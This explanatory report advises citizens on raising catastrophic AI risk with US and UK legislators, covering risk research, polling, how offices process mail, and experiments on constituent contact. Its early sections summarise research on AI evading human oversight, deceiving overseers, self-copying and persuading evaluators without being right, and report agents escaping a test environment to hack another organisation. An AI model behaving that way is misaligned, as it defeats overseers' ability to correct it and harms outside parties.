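# How ordinary citizens can raise catastrophic AI risk with legislators credibly

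## What citizens are warning about and what legislators can do

People without technical training or political office increasingly write to, call and meet their elected representatives to warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most evidence on how such contact works comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. The evidence on AI in particular is more recent and more limited, and much of it comes from campaign groups describing their own work.

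Citizens are warning about several things, and a legislator may accept one and reject another. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. This could happen through misuse, such as terrorists using AI to help create a pathogen, or through loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction risk is the subset of catastrophic risk in which humanity does not survive. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The current US administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so a letter to Washington that uses the word needs to define it.

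Definitions of loss of control vary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says it begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper describes a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to oversee. It also describes an active form, in which AI systems work around human oversight. It concentrates on the active form because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that only misbehaves.

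### Why some researchers expect trained systems to escape control

For most of the history of AI, engineers broke a task into parts, designed each part, and could usually predict what a change to the design would do. *Written Testimony*, which the Berkeley computer scientist Russell gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, explained how deep learning changed this. Developers now start with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic process adjusts them slightly, quintillions of times, to improve the network's performance on a vast body of data. Developers can look up any of the numbers, but they largely cannot tell how those numbers produce the network's behaviour. Bourgon (2023), in a *Written statement* for a Senate forum on AI, compared the process to growing something rather than building it. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a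 non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe.

A developer therefore cannot just write a goal into the system. Training rewards behaviour, and the system may learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two experiments in which something like this happened. In one, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In the other, AI systems that learned from feedback on their answers grew more skilled at persuading people that those answers were right, without getting more of them right. Neither failure did any harm, and both are easy to explain to someone who has never written code.

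The worry grows as AI systems become more capable. An agent pursuing almost any goal will do better if it has more resources, keeps running and stops others from interfering, so a capable system might seek those things without any hostility towards people. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Bourgon pointed out that over the last 10,000 years humans have wiped out many other species, mostly without hating them, because human goals conflicted with those species' needs. On this view, human extinction is the most likely result if developers build smarter-than-human AI before they learn how to align it with human interests. Bourgon told the senators in the same statement that the systems of 2023 posed no such threat.

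Experiments so far give this reasoning patchy support. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies that tested for eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-copying. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. Models deceived their overseers in several experiments, but the set-ups were artificial. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, and the evidence leaned against models understanding their own situation. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so their modest verdict deserves some trust.

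Their review, however, only covers systems up to mid-2025. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks". In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online community where developers share AI models, as Pointer reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026). The incident was not a catastrophe, but the agents reached another organisation's real systems, which provides the kind of evidence from outside artificial tests that Uuk and colleagues had found most lacking.

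### The 2023 statement, and the disagreement about probability

The best-known public version of the warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included Russell, Bill Gates, several professors at Chinese universities, and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the US House of Representatives. The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact, and acknowledged in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)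 that the leaders of Meta had not signed. The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy, which probably made it easier for people with very different views to sign.

Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The usual reference point is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which included a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, the 5% is not the researchers' estimate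 of extinction alone.

Individual experts' estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates, including 10–20% from Hinton, 20% from Bengio, 10–25% from Amodei and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with others close to zero. These numbers are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame, some mean extinction and others a permanent loss of human power, and each figure depends on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

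Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their median estimate was 10%, with far less spread than among researchers. In Kauk's view, the models' answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing, so a person who asks a chatbot may come away believing in a consensus that does not exist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% before it began. People who choose to write to a legislator may be self-selected, as these attendees were, and may start much further from the typical researcher's view than they realise.

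### What the public thinks

Americans in late 2026 are worried about AI in general and divided about the risk of extinction. In an Associated Press-NORC Center poll of US adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast", according to Pointer. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

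In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked directly, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (wording quoted in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which add up to the 73% that campaigners like to quote. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

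The words "could potentially" set a low bar, because someone who thinks the danger is remote can still be somewhat concerned about it. Fewer people agree when the question is more demanding. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked in October how great a risk various harms were, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of many jobs disappearing, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a September poll for Politico, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). A citizen who tells a legislator's office that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them has misread the polling,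 and a staffer can find that out in a minute.

More people support action on AI than believe the worst outcome will happen. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Most believe the country needs it to compete, and they would rather slow it down than stop it.

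### What a legislator can do about it

A single legislator cannot make AI safe, but each has a set of ordinary tools. They work somewhat differently in Washington and in London.

| Tool | In the US Congress | In the UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | On the floor and in the member's own committees | In the whole House and in committees; party whips tell most members how to vote |
| Co-sponsorship | Members add their names to a colleague's bill | Backbenchers sign a colleague's motion or support a private member's bill |
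| Amendments | Members propose changes in committee, and on the floor where the rules allow | Members propose changes as a bill goes through; the chair or Speaker selects which to debate |
| Committee questions | Members question witnesses at hearings | Select committees question ministers, officials and companies; members can also send ministers written questions |
| Letters | To federal agencies, the White House or companies | To ministers, often on behalf of a constituent (a person who lives in the member's area) |
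| Public statements | Floor speeches, press releases, open letters | Speeches in debates, articles, open letters |

Members can change the law through votes and amendments, but only when a bill is advancing, which they seldom control. A member can decide alone to send a letter, ask a question or make a statement, as Lieu did when he signed the 2023 statement. Questions can also come before legislation. Russell testified to a subcommittee led by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, one of several current bills that deal with loss of control, though there is no evidence that the testimony caused the bill.

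Some members of Congress already raise the risks of AI themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story posted on Representative Dave Min's website, describes a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" that a House Oversight subcommittee held with company executives and academics on 16 April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people in their districts. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pictured a house on fire in ten years. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but urged the government to fund research into AI safety.

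Only Crane's question was plainly about extinction. Other members raised pornographic deepfakes, federal workers who paste sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factory automation to Star Trek and asked how districts could attract AI firms. A citizen's warning competes with topics like these for legislators' attention.

Four things have to happen before that warning leads a legislator to use any of the tools in the table. First, the office has to read and record it. Second, the legislator, or a staffer the legislator trusts, has to believe the danger is real enough to consider. Third, the legislator has to judge it important compared with everything else that constituents, colleagues and party leaders want that week. Fourth, someone has to turn the concern into an action that the legislator has the power to take. In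 April, Frost already believed the danger was real and important, but he told the room he lacked "faith in this institution to actually put the common sense guardrails in place".

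## What happens to a message in a legislator's office

Before a legislator can weigh a warning about AI, someone in the office has to read and record it. Congress received about 200 million letters and internet messages in 2004, four times as many as in 1995, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*. All of the growth came over the internet, and members' personal staffs did not grow with it. The Foundation is a non-profit that advises congressional offices and trains citizens' groups to lobby them.

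Congress also receives many phone calls. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that constituents make more than 81 million calls to Congress a year, according to the transcript in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). In February 2025, during the upheaval in federal agencies under President Trump, Senator Lisa Murkowski said the Senate was receiving 1,600 calls a minute, according to Roll Call's *'Overwhelmed and underwater'* (2025).

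A fairly small part of the public sends these messages. The political scientist Michael Neblo surveyed 1,001 US adults in 2025, and about 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People tend to overstate their civic activity, so *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo 2025) put the true figure at about one in seven.

### One email through a congressional office

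When a constituent emails a member of the House about loss of control over AI and asks for a committee hearing, what happens next depends on the office. "There are 435 different ways it's done," one representative told Claire Abernathy, a political scientist who surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. But the offices had enough in common for her to trace the usual path in *Managing constituent correspondence*. Her figures are more than a decade old, but no other study of House offices measures these routines so closely.

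Staff first check whether the sender lives in the district. Every kind of office that Abernathy studied gave high priority to recording contact details, which identify the sender as a resident and tell staff where to send the reply. Many state legislative offices throw away messages from non-constituents, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*. An email without a home address may therefore be ignored, even if its argument is good.

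The email then enters a database. Correspondence software logs emails automatically, and 95% of the offices in Abernathy's study kept a record of every letter and email. Staff had to enter everything else by hand, and often didn't: 79% of offices recorded phone calls, 9% Facebook messages and 6% Twitter messages. A handful of private vendors own the databases. Ken Ward, who runs the House's in-house technology team, described a case in which a member's office lost all its constituent records because of one vendor's technical limitations (Ward (2025), in *The Future of Constituent Engagement*).

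An intern, a staff assistant or a legislative correspondent (the junior staffer who drafts replies to constituents) usually logs messages. Staff tagged each message by issue in 89% of offices, but noted which side the writer took in only 65%. Complaints about AI now cover so many subjects that a letter about extinction could easily end up under "technology", next to letters about data centres and deepfakes, and in about a third of offices the record would not show what the writer wanted.

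Tags let staff handle messages in batches. When enough people write about the same subject, the office sends them all a standard letter that thanks them and states the member's position. The correspondent who drafts that letter rarely advises the member. The adviser is a legislative assistant, who researches policy and drafts legislation, according to the guide to office roles in *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. So far, the email about loss of control has reached a junior staffer and a database, and it still has to reach someone with a say in policy.

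Most offices circulate a mail report, a regular summary of constituent messages, to the rest of the staff. Abernathy found that 34% of offices listed every issue constituents had raised, 49% listed only the "top" issues, those with the most messages, and 17% listed none. Many reports dealt mainly with the office's workload, such as how many letters had come in and how many still needed an answer. Only nine offices said their report counted how many constituents were on each side of an issue. A single email about loss of control would not appear in most of these reports unless other people wrote about AI in the same period. Even then, the member might learn that AI was a popular topic without learning what people wanted done.

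Current and former staffers say they sometimes set aside an unusual or moving personal letter and pass it to a colleague or to the member, who may read it and answer it personally. Nobody has counted how often this happens. It depends on a junior staffer noticing the letter among hundreds of others, so a writer can make it more likely but cannot guarantee it.

### A British MP's office

A British MP has far fewer people to share the work. The essay series that includes Williamson's *AI in parliaments* puts the total at 3,500 staff, or about five for each of the 650 MPs. They divide their time between policy letters and casework, which is helping constituents with problems such as housing or welfare benefits. Terry Jermy, the Labour MP for South West Norfolk, wrote that MPs received 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s, and that most now get well over 200 emails a day. Jermy added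 that the number of MPs' staff rose by 78% between 1999 and 2021, far less than the growth in correspondence.

Inboxes vary between offices. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, the MP for Northampton South reported getting more than 500 emails a week. They ranged from charities' template campaigns to complex legal problems, and the same caseworkers handled both.

MPs' offices generally attend first to people who need specific and sometimes urgent help, PoliticsHome reported in an article on MPs' casework. A constituent facing eviction will therefore usually come before one worried about superintelligence. Offices vary in how they handle everything else. Some MPs try to write individual answers to specific policy questions, though not to mass campaign emails. Lizzi Collinge, the Labour MP for Morecambe and Lunesdale, finds that writing these answers helps her think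 a policy through, but it takes time. Some constituents assume that a reply written just for them is boilerplate.

An MP's small staff may help British constituents who write in, because fewer people stand between them and the MP. In Collinge's case, a specific question can get the MP thinking about the subject. In Washington, the same question would probably have got no further than a legislative correspondent.

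### Personal messages and form messages

Campaigners often tell volunteers that a personal message, in which a constituent writes their own reasons, counts for much more than a form message, which a campaign writes for many people to send. This claim rests largely on the Congressional Management Foundation's surveys of congressional staff. The foundation asked staff to imagine that their member "has not already arrived at a firm decision" on an issue and to rate how much influence various kinds of contact with the Washington office might have.

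The 2010 survey had 260 respondents, of whom 194 senior managers and mail staff answered this question. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Communicating with Congress* (2011) reports the survey in detail. The 2015 survey had 233 respondents, all chiefs of staff, communications directors, legislative directors or legislative assistants, and about 190 answered it. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports the 2015 results.

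| Kind of contact | "Some" or "a lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot" of influence, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 97% | 94% |
| Personal email | 88% | 92% |
| Personal postal letter | 90% | 88% |
| Phone call | 86% | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 82% | 83% |
| Form email | 51% | 56% |

Staff saw little difference between paper and email, but cared much more about whether the constituent had personally written the message. The gap looks even wider in the share of staff who chose "a lot" of influence. In 2010, 46% chose it for a visit, 19% for a personal email and 1% for a form email.

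A small number of personal messages may be enough to get an office to consider a request. In another of the Foundation's surveys, 70% of staff said that fewer than 50 personal emails would be enough, and 16% said the same of fewer than 50 form emails. These figures are second-hand, from *Congressional Management Foundation Resources*, a page that the campaign group Citizens' Climate Lobby provides for its volunteers. Getting an office to consider a request is also far short of changing a vote, but a local group could plausibly organise 50 people.

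Many staff also doubt that constituents knowingly send form messages. The Foundation's 2004 survey found half of staff doubtful and another 25% unsure. In 2010, 53% agreed that most form campaigns go out "without the constituent's knowledge or approval", and 22% disagreed. In 2015, 47% agreed, which the text of *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* mistakenly calls "more than half". A constituent who clicks "send" on a campaign's website may be sincere, but the staffer who opens the message has no easy way to tell. One House legislative assistant complained to the Foundation that generic emails drown out people who write about things they know.

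Form messages still help because they add to the count that pushes an issue into the "top issues" of a mail report. Personal messages add to the count too, and they give staff something to pass on. In the 2015 survey, 91% of staff said it was helpful for a message to explain how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9% said that messages frequently did so. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%.

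### How far to trust what staff say

All of these numbers are based on what staff say about influence. None of the surveys compared the answers with what members later did, such as how they voted or which bills they co-sponsored. Field experiments, which compare legislators who receive messages with legislators who do not, are a better test of whether messages change what members do.

The question also makes it easy to give a generous answer, because it is about what "might" influence an undecided member, and few staffers would tell a surveyor that their boss ignores constituents. More than 80% said lobbyists' visits would have at least some influence too, so the combined figures barely distinguish one kind of contact from another. They can also make changes over time hard to see. In 2004, 44% of staff said personal postal letters would have "a lot" of influence on an undecided member. By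 2010 only 20% did, although 90% still said the letters would have at least some.

The Foundation invited every House chief of staff to take part in 2010, but its percentages imply that only about 54 did, or roughly one in eight. Those who responded may care more about constituent communication than their colleagues do. The Foundation also has a financial interest in the results, since it runs a subscription programme for advocacy groups, and an association of association executives helped pay for the 2017 report. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the general preference for personal over form messages, which appears in every survey and for which junior staff give the same reasons in interviews and comments.

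Fitch and colleagues point out that most decisions in Congress are obscure, but concede that on the few high-profile ones that could affect a politician's re-election, "many other factors are involved". Campaigners seldom repeat this caveat. A request to add a question about loss of control to a hearing is still obscure, but a vote on banning superintelligence would be high-profile.

Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed junior staff in 26 congressional offices about what they do with constituents' messages. Their answers, summarised in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, were much gloomier. Offices mainly used messages to roughly track opinion and to decide which replies to send. A typical database entry recorded only "Pro/Con" and a bill number. Staff considered the great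 majority of calls, emails and faxes irrelevant to policy decisions, because constituents were poorly informed, got in touch at the wrong time or raised something the member was not working on. They also said that easy, automated campaigns had greatly reduced the value of electronic messages. McDonald concluded that constituents' messages rarely influence policy.

The two studies disagree partly because they had different respondents. McDonald's respondents handle every message that arrives, most of which go no further, while the Foundation's 2015 respondents were mostly senior people who see the small share that do. The Foundation made a similar point in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress*. It praised McDonald's work, said that some of it took place in the Foundation's offices, and warned against applying the findings to senior staff. The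 respondents also answered different questions. McDonald's described what usually happens to a message, and the Foundation's described what could happen if the member were undecided. Both accounts can be true, so a citizen writing about AI should expect that the message will probably go no further than the staff who first handle it, while still trying to influence the member.

Even senior congressional staff often misjudged what their constituents wanted, according to a survey by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018). They also tended to see letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents. An office that hears from both an AI company and a worried resident may therefore treat the company's letter as the better guide to local opinion.

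### Messages written by AI

Staff value a personal message partly because it takes some effort to write, which suggests that the writer cares. AI has weakened that signal, because a campaign can now give each supporter a letter with its own reasons and tone at almost no cost.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would notice machine-written letters. In 2020 they had undergraduates write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, on those letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 messages to 7,132 state legislators, according to Townhall's *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (2023), an opinion column that wrongly describes all the messages as machine-written. Brookings'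 *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that reply rates to the student-written and machine-written letters differed by only 2% overall and did not differ at all on three of the six issues.

A reply is weak evidence of influence, particularly if a junior staffer sends the same standard letter to everyone in a batch. But the experiment does show that offices answered GPT-3's letters almost as readily as students' letters. GPT-3 was far cruder than today's chatbots, so a staffer in 2026 would probably find it even harder to tell a machine's letter from a person's. However, all staffers now have reason to suspect a machine, which few had in 2020.

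Congress has responded mainly by giving its staff AI tools. The House adopted a formal AI policy in September 2024. By December 2025, 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and every office was due to have access the following month. Ward told the same December hearing that AI was already helping offices draft form letters. Automatic sorting of messages was still to come, and staff were looking for trends in their mail by hand. Ward also said that citizens and advocacy groups were already using AI to contact Congress.

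That had changed by August 2026, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that lawmakers and staffers were using AI to sort constituent mail, write speeches and draft amendments. One of Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staffers had pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. One AI program may now sort a constituent's email by topic, and another may write the reply.

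This could help people who write about unusual subjects. Software that processes the whole message could record that the writer fears loss of control and wants a hearing, where a hurried intern might have entered only "AI". It could also reduce a careful argument to the same summary as many other messages. The evidence does not yet show which happens more often.

Ward proposed a larger change, a secure store of constituents' messages that the House would control and many programs could use. A legislative assistant deciding whether the member should co-sponsor a bill could then see at once that, say, 500 constituents had written about it, and on which side. This would fill the biggest gap that Abernathy found in mail reports. In July 2026 Stephanie Bice, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said it had secured money for a major project to modernise constituent engagement. In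 the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee Chair Bice Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Modernizing Public Access*, she said that sending form letters to people who use the latest AI tools "doesn't cut it".

None of these tools establishes whether a person wrote a message or even knows about it. Federal agencies face the same problem with public comments on new rules, and some were considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such systems could also screen out honest people who use a chatbot to tidy up their English.

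RadicalxChange, a group that works on new forms of democracy, would rather change what offices count. Its *Building the canals before the flood* proposes a trial in five to ten volunteer offices, using software that looks for positions shared by people who usually disagree. Under that method, a position would gain weight from the support of both parties' voters, but not from ten thousand copies of the same opinion. Worry about AI has some of this cross-party support, as the polls on the pace of development show.

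British MPs are having much the same argument. In November 2025 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah told the Commons about an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots". Onwurah complained that Copilot kept offering to write emails but did not help manage incoming ones (Westminster Brief's *Technology*). Westminster Brief reported that by February 2026 Parliament's digital service was working with MPs on ways to filter and prioritise their mail. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty told PoliticsHome that using ChatGPT to answer constituents "makes a mockery of the role MPs play" (Crowther).

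The Foundation's surveys predate all of this, so the high rating that staff gave personal emails in 2015 may no longer hold. Neblo warned in 2025 that cheap digital channels can make messages seem less authentic to staff. Visits and phone calls have probably lost less credibility, because a staffer can ask a question and hear whether the person understands the answer. An email can still include details that a campaign's software is unlikely to have, such as what the member said at a town hall the writer attended. A letter warning about the dangers of AI is also easy for a staffer to mock if it reads as though AI wrote it.

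## Whether contact from constituents changes what legislators do

Congressional staff say that personal messages can influence an undecided member. Field experiments test this by randomly choosing which legislators will hear from constituents, so a large difference in votes between legislators who were contacted and those who weren't is probably due to the contact. Few such experiments exist, and the best known took place in American state legislatures and concerned smoking, bullying and a state budget.

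### Emails in New Hampshire and phone calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan ran the New Hampshire experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. The coalition asked its supporters to email legislators, and its software sent the emails only to those Bergan had randomly picked from a group of 120. The study then followed two pivotal votes, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020). The emails raised support on those votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, according to Bergan's later summary in *Ask the expert* (2023).

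The effect in New Hampshire was very large for so little effort. Each targeted legislator received about three emails on average, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post reviewing the evidence for people interested in AI safety and other causes. Legislators there represent only about 3,000 people each, so that is about one email per thousand residents. The post includes a guess that most of the emails were form messages. If that is right, form messages worked far better in New Hampshire than congressional staff would have predicted.

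The estimate is also imprecise. If Bergan had split the 120 legislators into two equal groups, and half of each group would have supported the bill anyway, a simple comparison on one vote would have a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because only a large estimate stands out from chance. The emails probably helped, but 20 points is a poor guide to the effect of another campaign.

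The Michigan experiment took place in 2011, when a health charity, the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, was campaigning for a bill that would require every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, sorted 148 state legislators by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and other characteristics to make the groups similar, then randomly assigned them to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. Over two weeks, a consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short script about a Michigan student who had killed himself after an assault, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote for the bill. The firm transferred those who agreed straight to the legislator's office.

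Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The callers were real constituents, but they did not call on their own initiative, and most of what they knew about the bill may have come from the script. An organised campaign can apparently work even when each person spends only a few minutes on it.

In *Writing Your Representatives*, more calls did not produce more votes. The group with a target of 65 calls had a slightly weaker result than the other two, though the study was too small to distinguish between them reliably. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most subjects that even a few calls are enough. A few residents who phone about AI might therefore achieve most of what a larger group could, at least in a state legislature.

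Bergan and Cole also tested whether ten characteristics of the legislators, such as seniority and the closeness of their last election, changed the effect. Only being a Republican appeared to matter, and that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for running ten tests. But with 148 legislators, the study could easily have missed real differences.

The bill suited this kind of campaign because few other groups were working on it, the media paid it little attention, and the parties had no firm positions. Some Republicans did oppose it because they thought it would promote gay rights. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on better-known, more polarised issues.

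### Telling legislators what their districts think

Contact might work partly because legislators do not know what their constituents want. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, tested this in New Mexico in 2008, when the legislature met for a special session on the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and sent a randomly selected half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they do, and can when they have solid information about it.

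Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew his 2014 estimate that legislators who had received the results also influenced colleagues who had not, which would have nearly doubled the total effect. He had found a coding error, and concluded that there was too little evidence that the information had spread at all. The correction does not affect Butler and Nickerson's own result, but campaigners who quote the doubled figure are repeating a withdrawn estimate.

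Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later had much less success when they invited more than 2,300 American legislators to use an online dashboard showing what their constituents thought about a range of policies. Despite repeated reminders, only about one in ten opened it, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging local opinion. Butler and Nickerson had sent legislators an answer to a question they were about to vote on, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look for information that they might not need that week. A citizen who has local polling on AI will probably do better to send one relevant figure just before a decision than to offer a general report.

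Legislators also tend to think less of people who disagree with them. In two online surveys, Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to judge the writer of an imaginary letter about a controversial policy. Bergan reports that the policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the letter opposed their own view, and found the same pattern among local officials judging an email about the minimum wage. Citing a study in the email partly reduced this bias. The bias could limit the effect of letters about AI, because the legislators who most need to hear the warning may be the quickest to decide that the writer does not understand the subject.

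If messages inform members of Congress about their districts, members whose offices keep better records of those messages should vote with their districts more often. Abernathy (2015), in *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, tested this with 87 House members from her survey of congressional offices. She compared their votes on five bills with how people in their districts said they would have voted, and checked whether agreement was related to each of six office practices, such as recording which side a writer took and circulating regular mail reports. Only three of the thirty results were statistically significant, and in two of those the practice was associated with less agreement. For example, members whose offices recorded every email, letter, call and fax were less likely to match their districts on repealing the Affordable Care Act.

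At the threshold Abernathy used, about three of thirty results would be significant by chance alone. One of the three significant results was considerably stronger than the threshold required. Members whose offices regularly circulated mail reports were about 31 points more likely to vote with their districts on the Keystone XL oil pipeline, but the reports made no clear difference on the other four bills. The study was not an experiment, and it measured how offices handled messages rather than whether a particular campaign changed a vote. It is still evidence against the idea that what constituents write reliably informs how members vote.

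Abernathy found that offices which recorded constituents' positions had more success with their own bills. Their share of the important legislation that received action in House committees was about 0.33 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average member's share in the sample was only 0.28%. Better-run offices may simply be better at both recording positions and advancing bills. Her own explanation is that offices use what constituents tell them to strengthen the case for bills they already want to pass. If she is right, a letter about losing control of AI would be most useful to a legislator who already takes the danger seriously and needs evidence that local people do too.

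### Meeting legislators in person

Staff rate a visit above every other kind of contact, but an experiment with a citizen who briefed legislators in person found no benefit. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with a disabled veteran in a southern state who had interned in the legislature and still campaigned on veterans' issues. He briefed 22 of the 24 legislators randomly assigned to him, each on four of sixteen bills to help veterans. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3% in the comparison group, which had no briefing.

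After adjusting for differences between the bills, Camp and colleagues estimated that his briefings reduced co-sponsorship by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true effect could be slightly positive, but a gain of more than about three points is unlikely. He was better connected than most citizens, and many legislators would have liked to support the bills.

A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust non-partisan staff more than outside advocates. The raw percentages overstate the evidence for this, because by chance the staffer had been assigned more of the popular bills. After adjustment, the staffer's advantage over the comparison group fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. But an earlier experiment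 in the same legislature had found a similar effect from staff briefings, so the conclusion may still be right.

The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature, where lobbyists for colleges emailed information about education funding to around 200 legislators and asked them to support the funding on Twitter. Hardly any did, and legislators who received the information were no more likely to do so than the others.

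These results do not contradict the ones from Michigan. The veteran met whichever legislators the researchers assigned him, so most of them presumably did not represent him, and he offered expertise rather than evidence of what local voters wanted. Camp and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Alan Yan that found some evidence that calls from constituents made state legislators more likely to back an interest group's bill. A call from the group's employee had no such effect. Living in the district may matter more than knowing the subject, which would be good news for people with no technical background, since they can still truthfully say they are constituents.

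Professional lobbyists can meet legislators socially, an option most constituents don't have. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that a lobbying firm ran in a state legislature. Legislators more often publicly supported the firm's preferred policy if a lobbyist met them socially, outside the office, than if the lobbyist met them at work or did not contact them.

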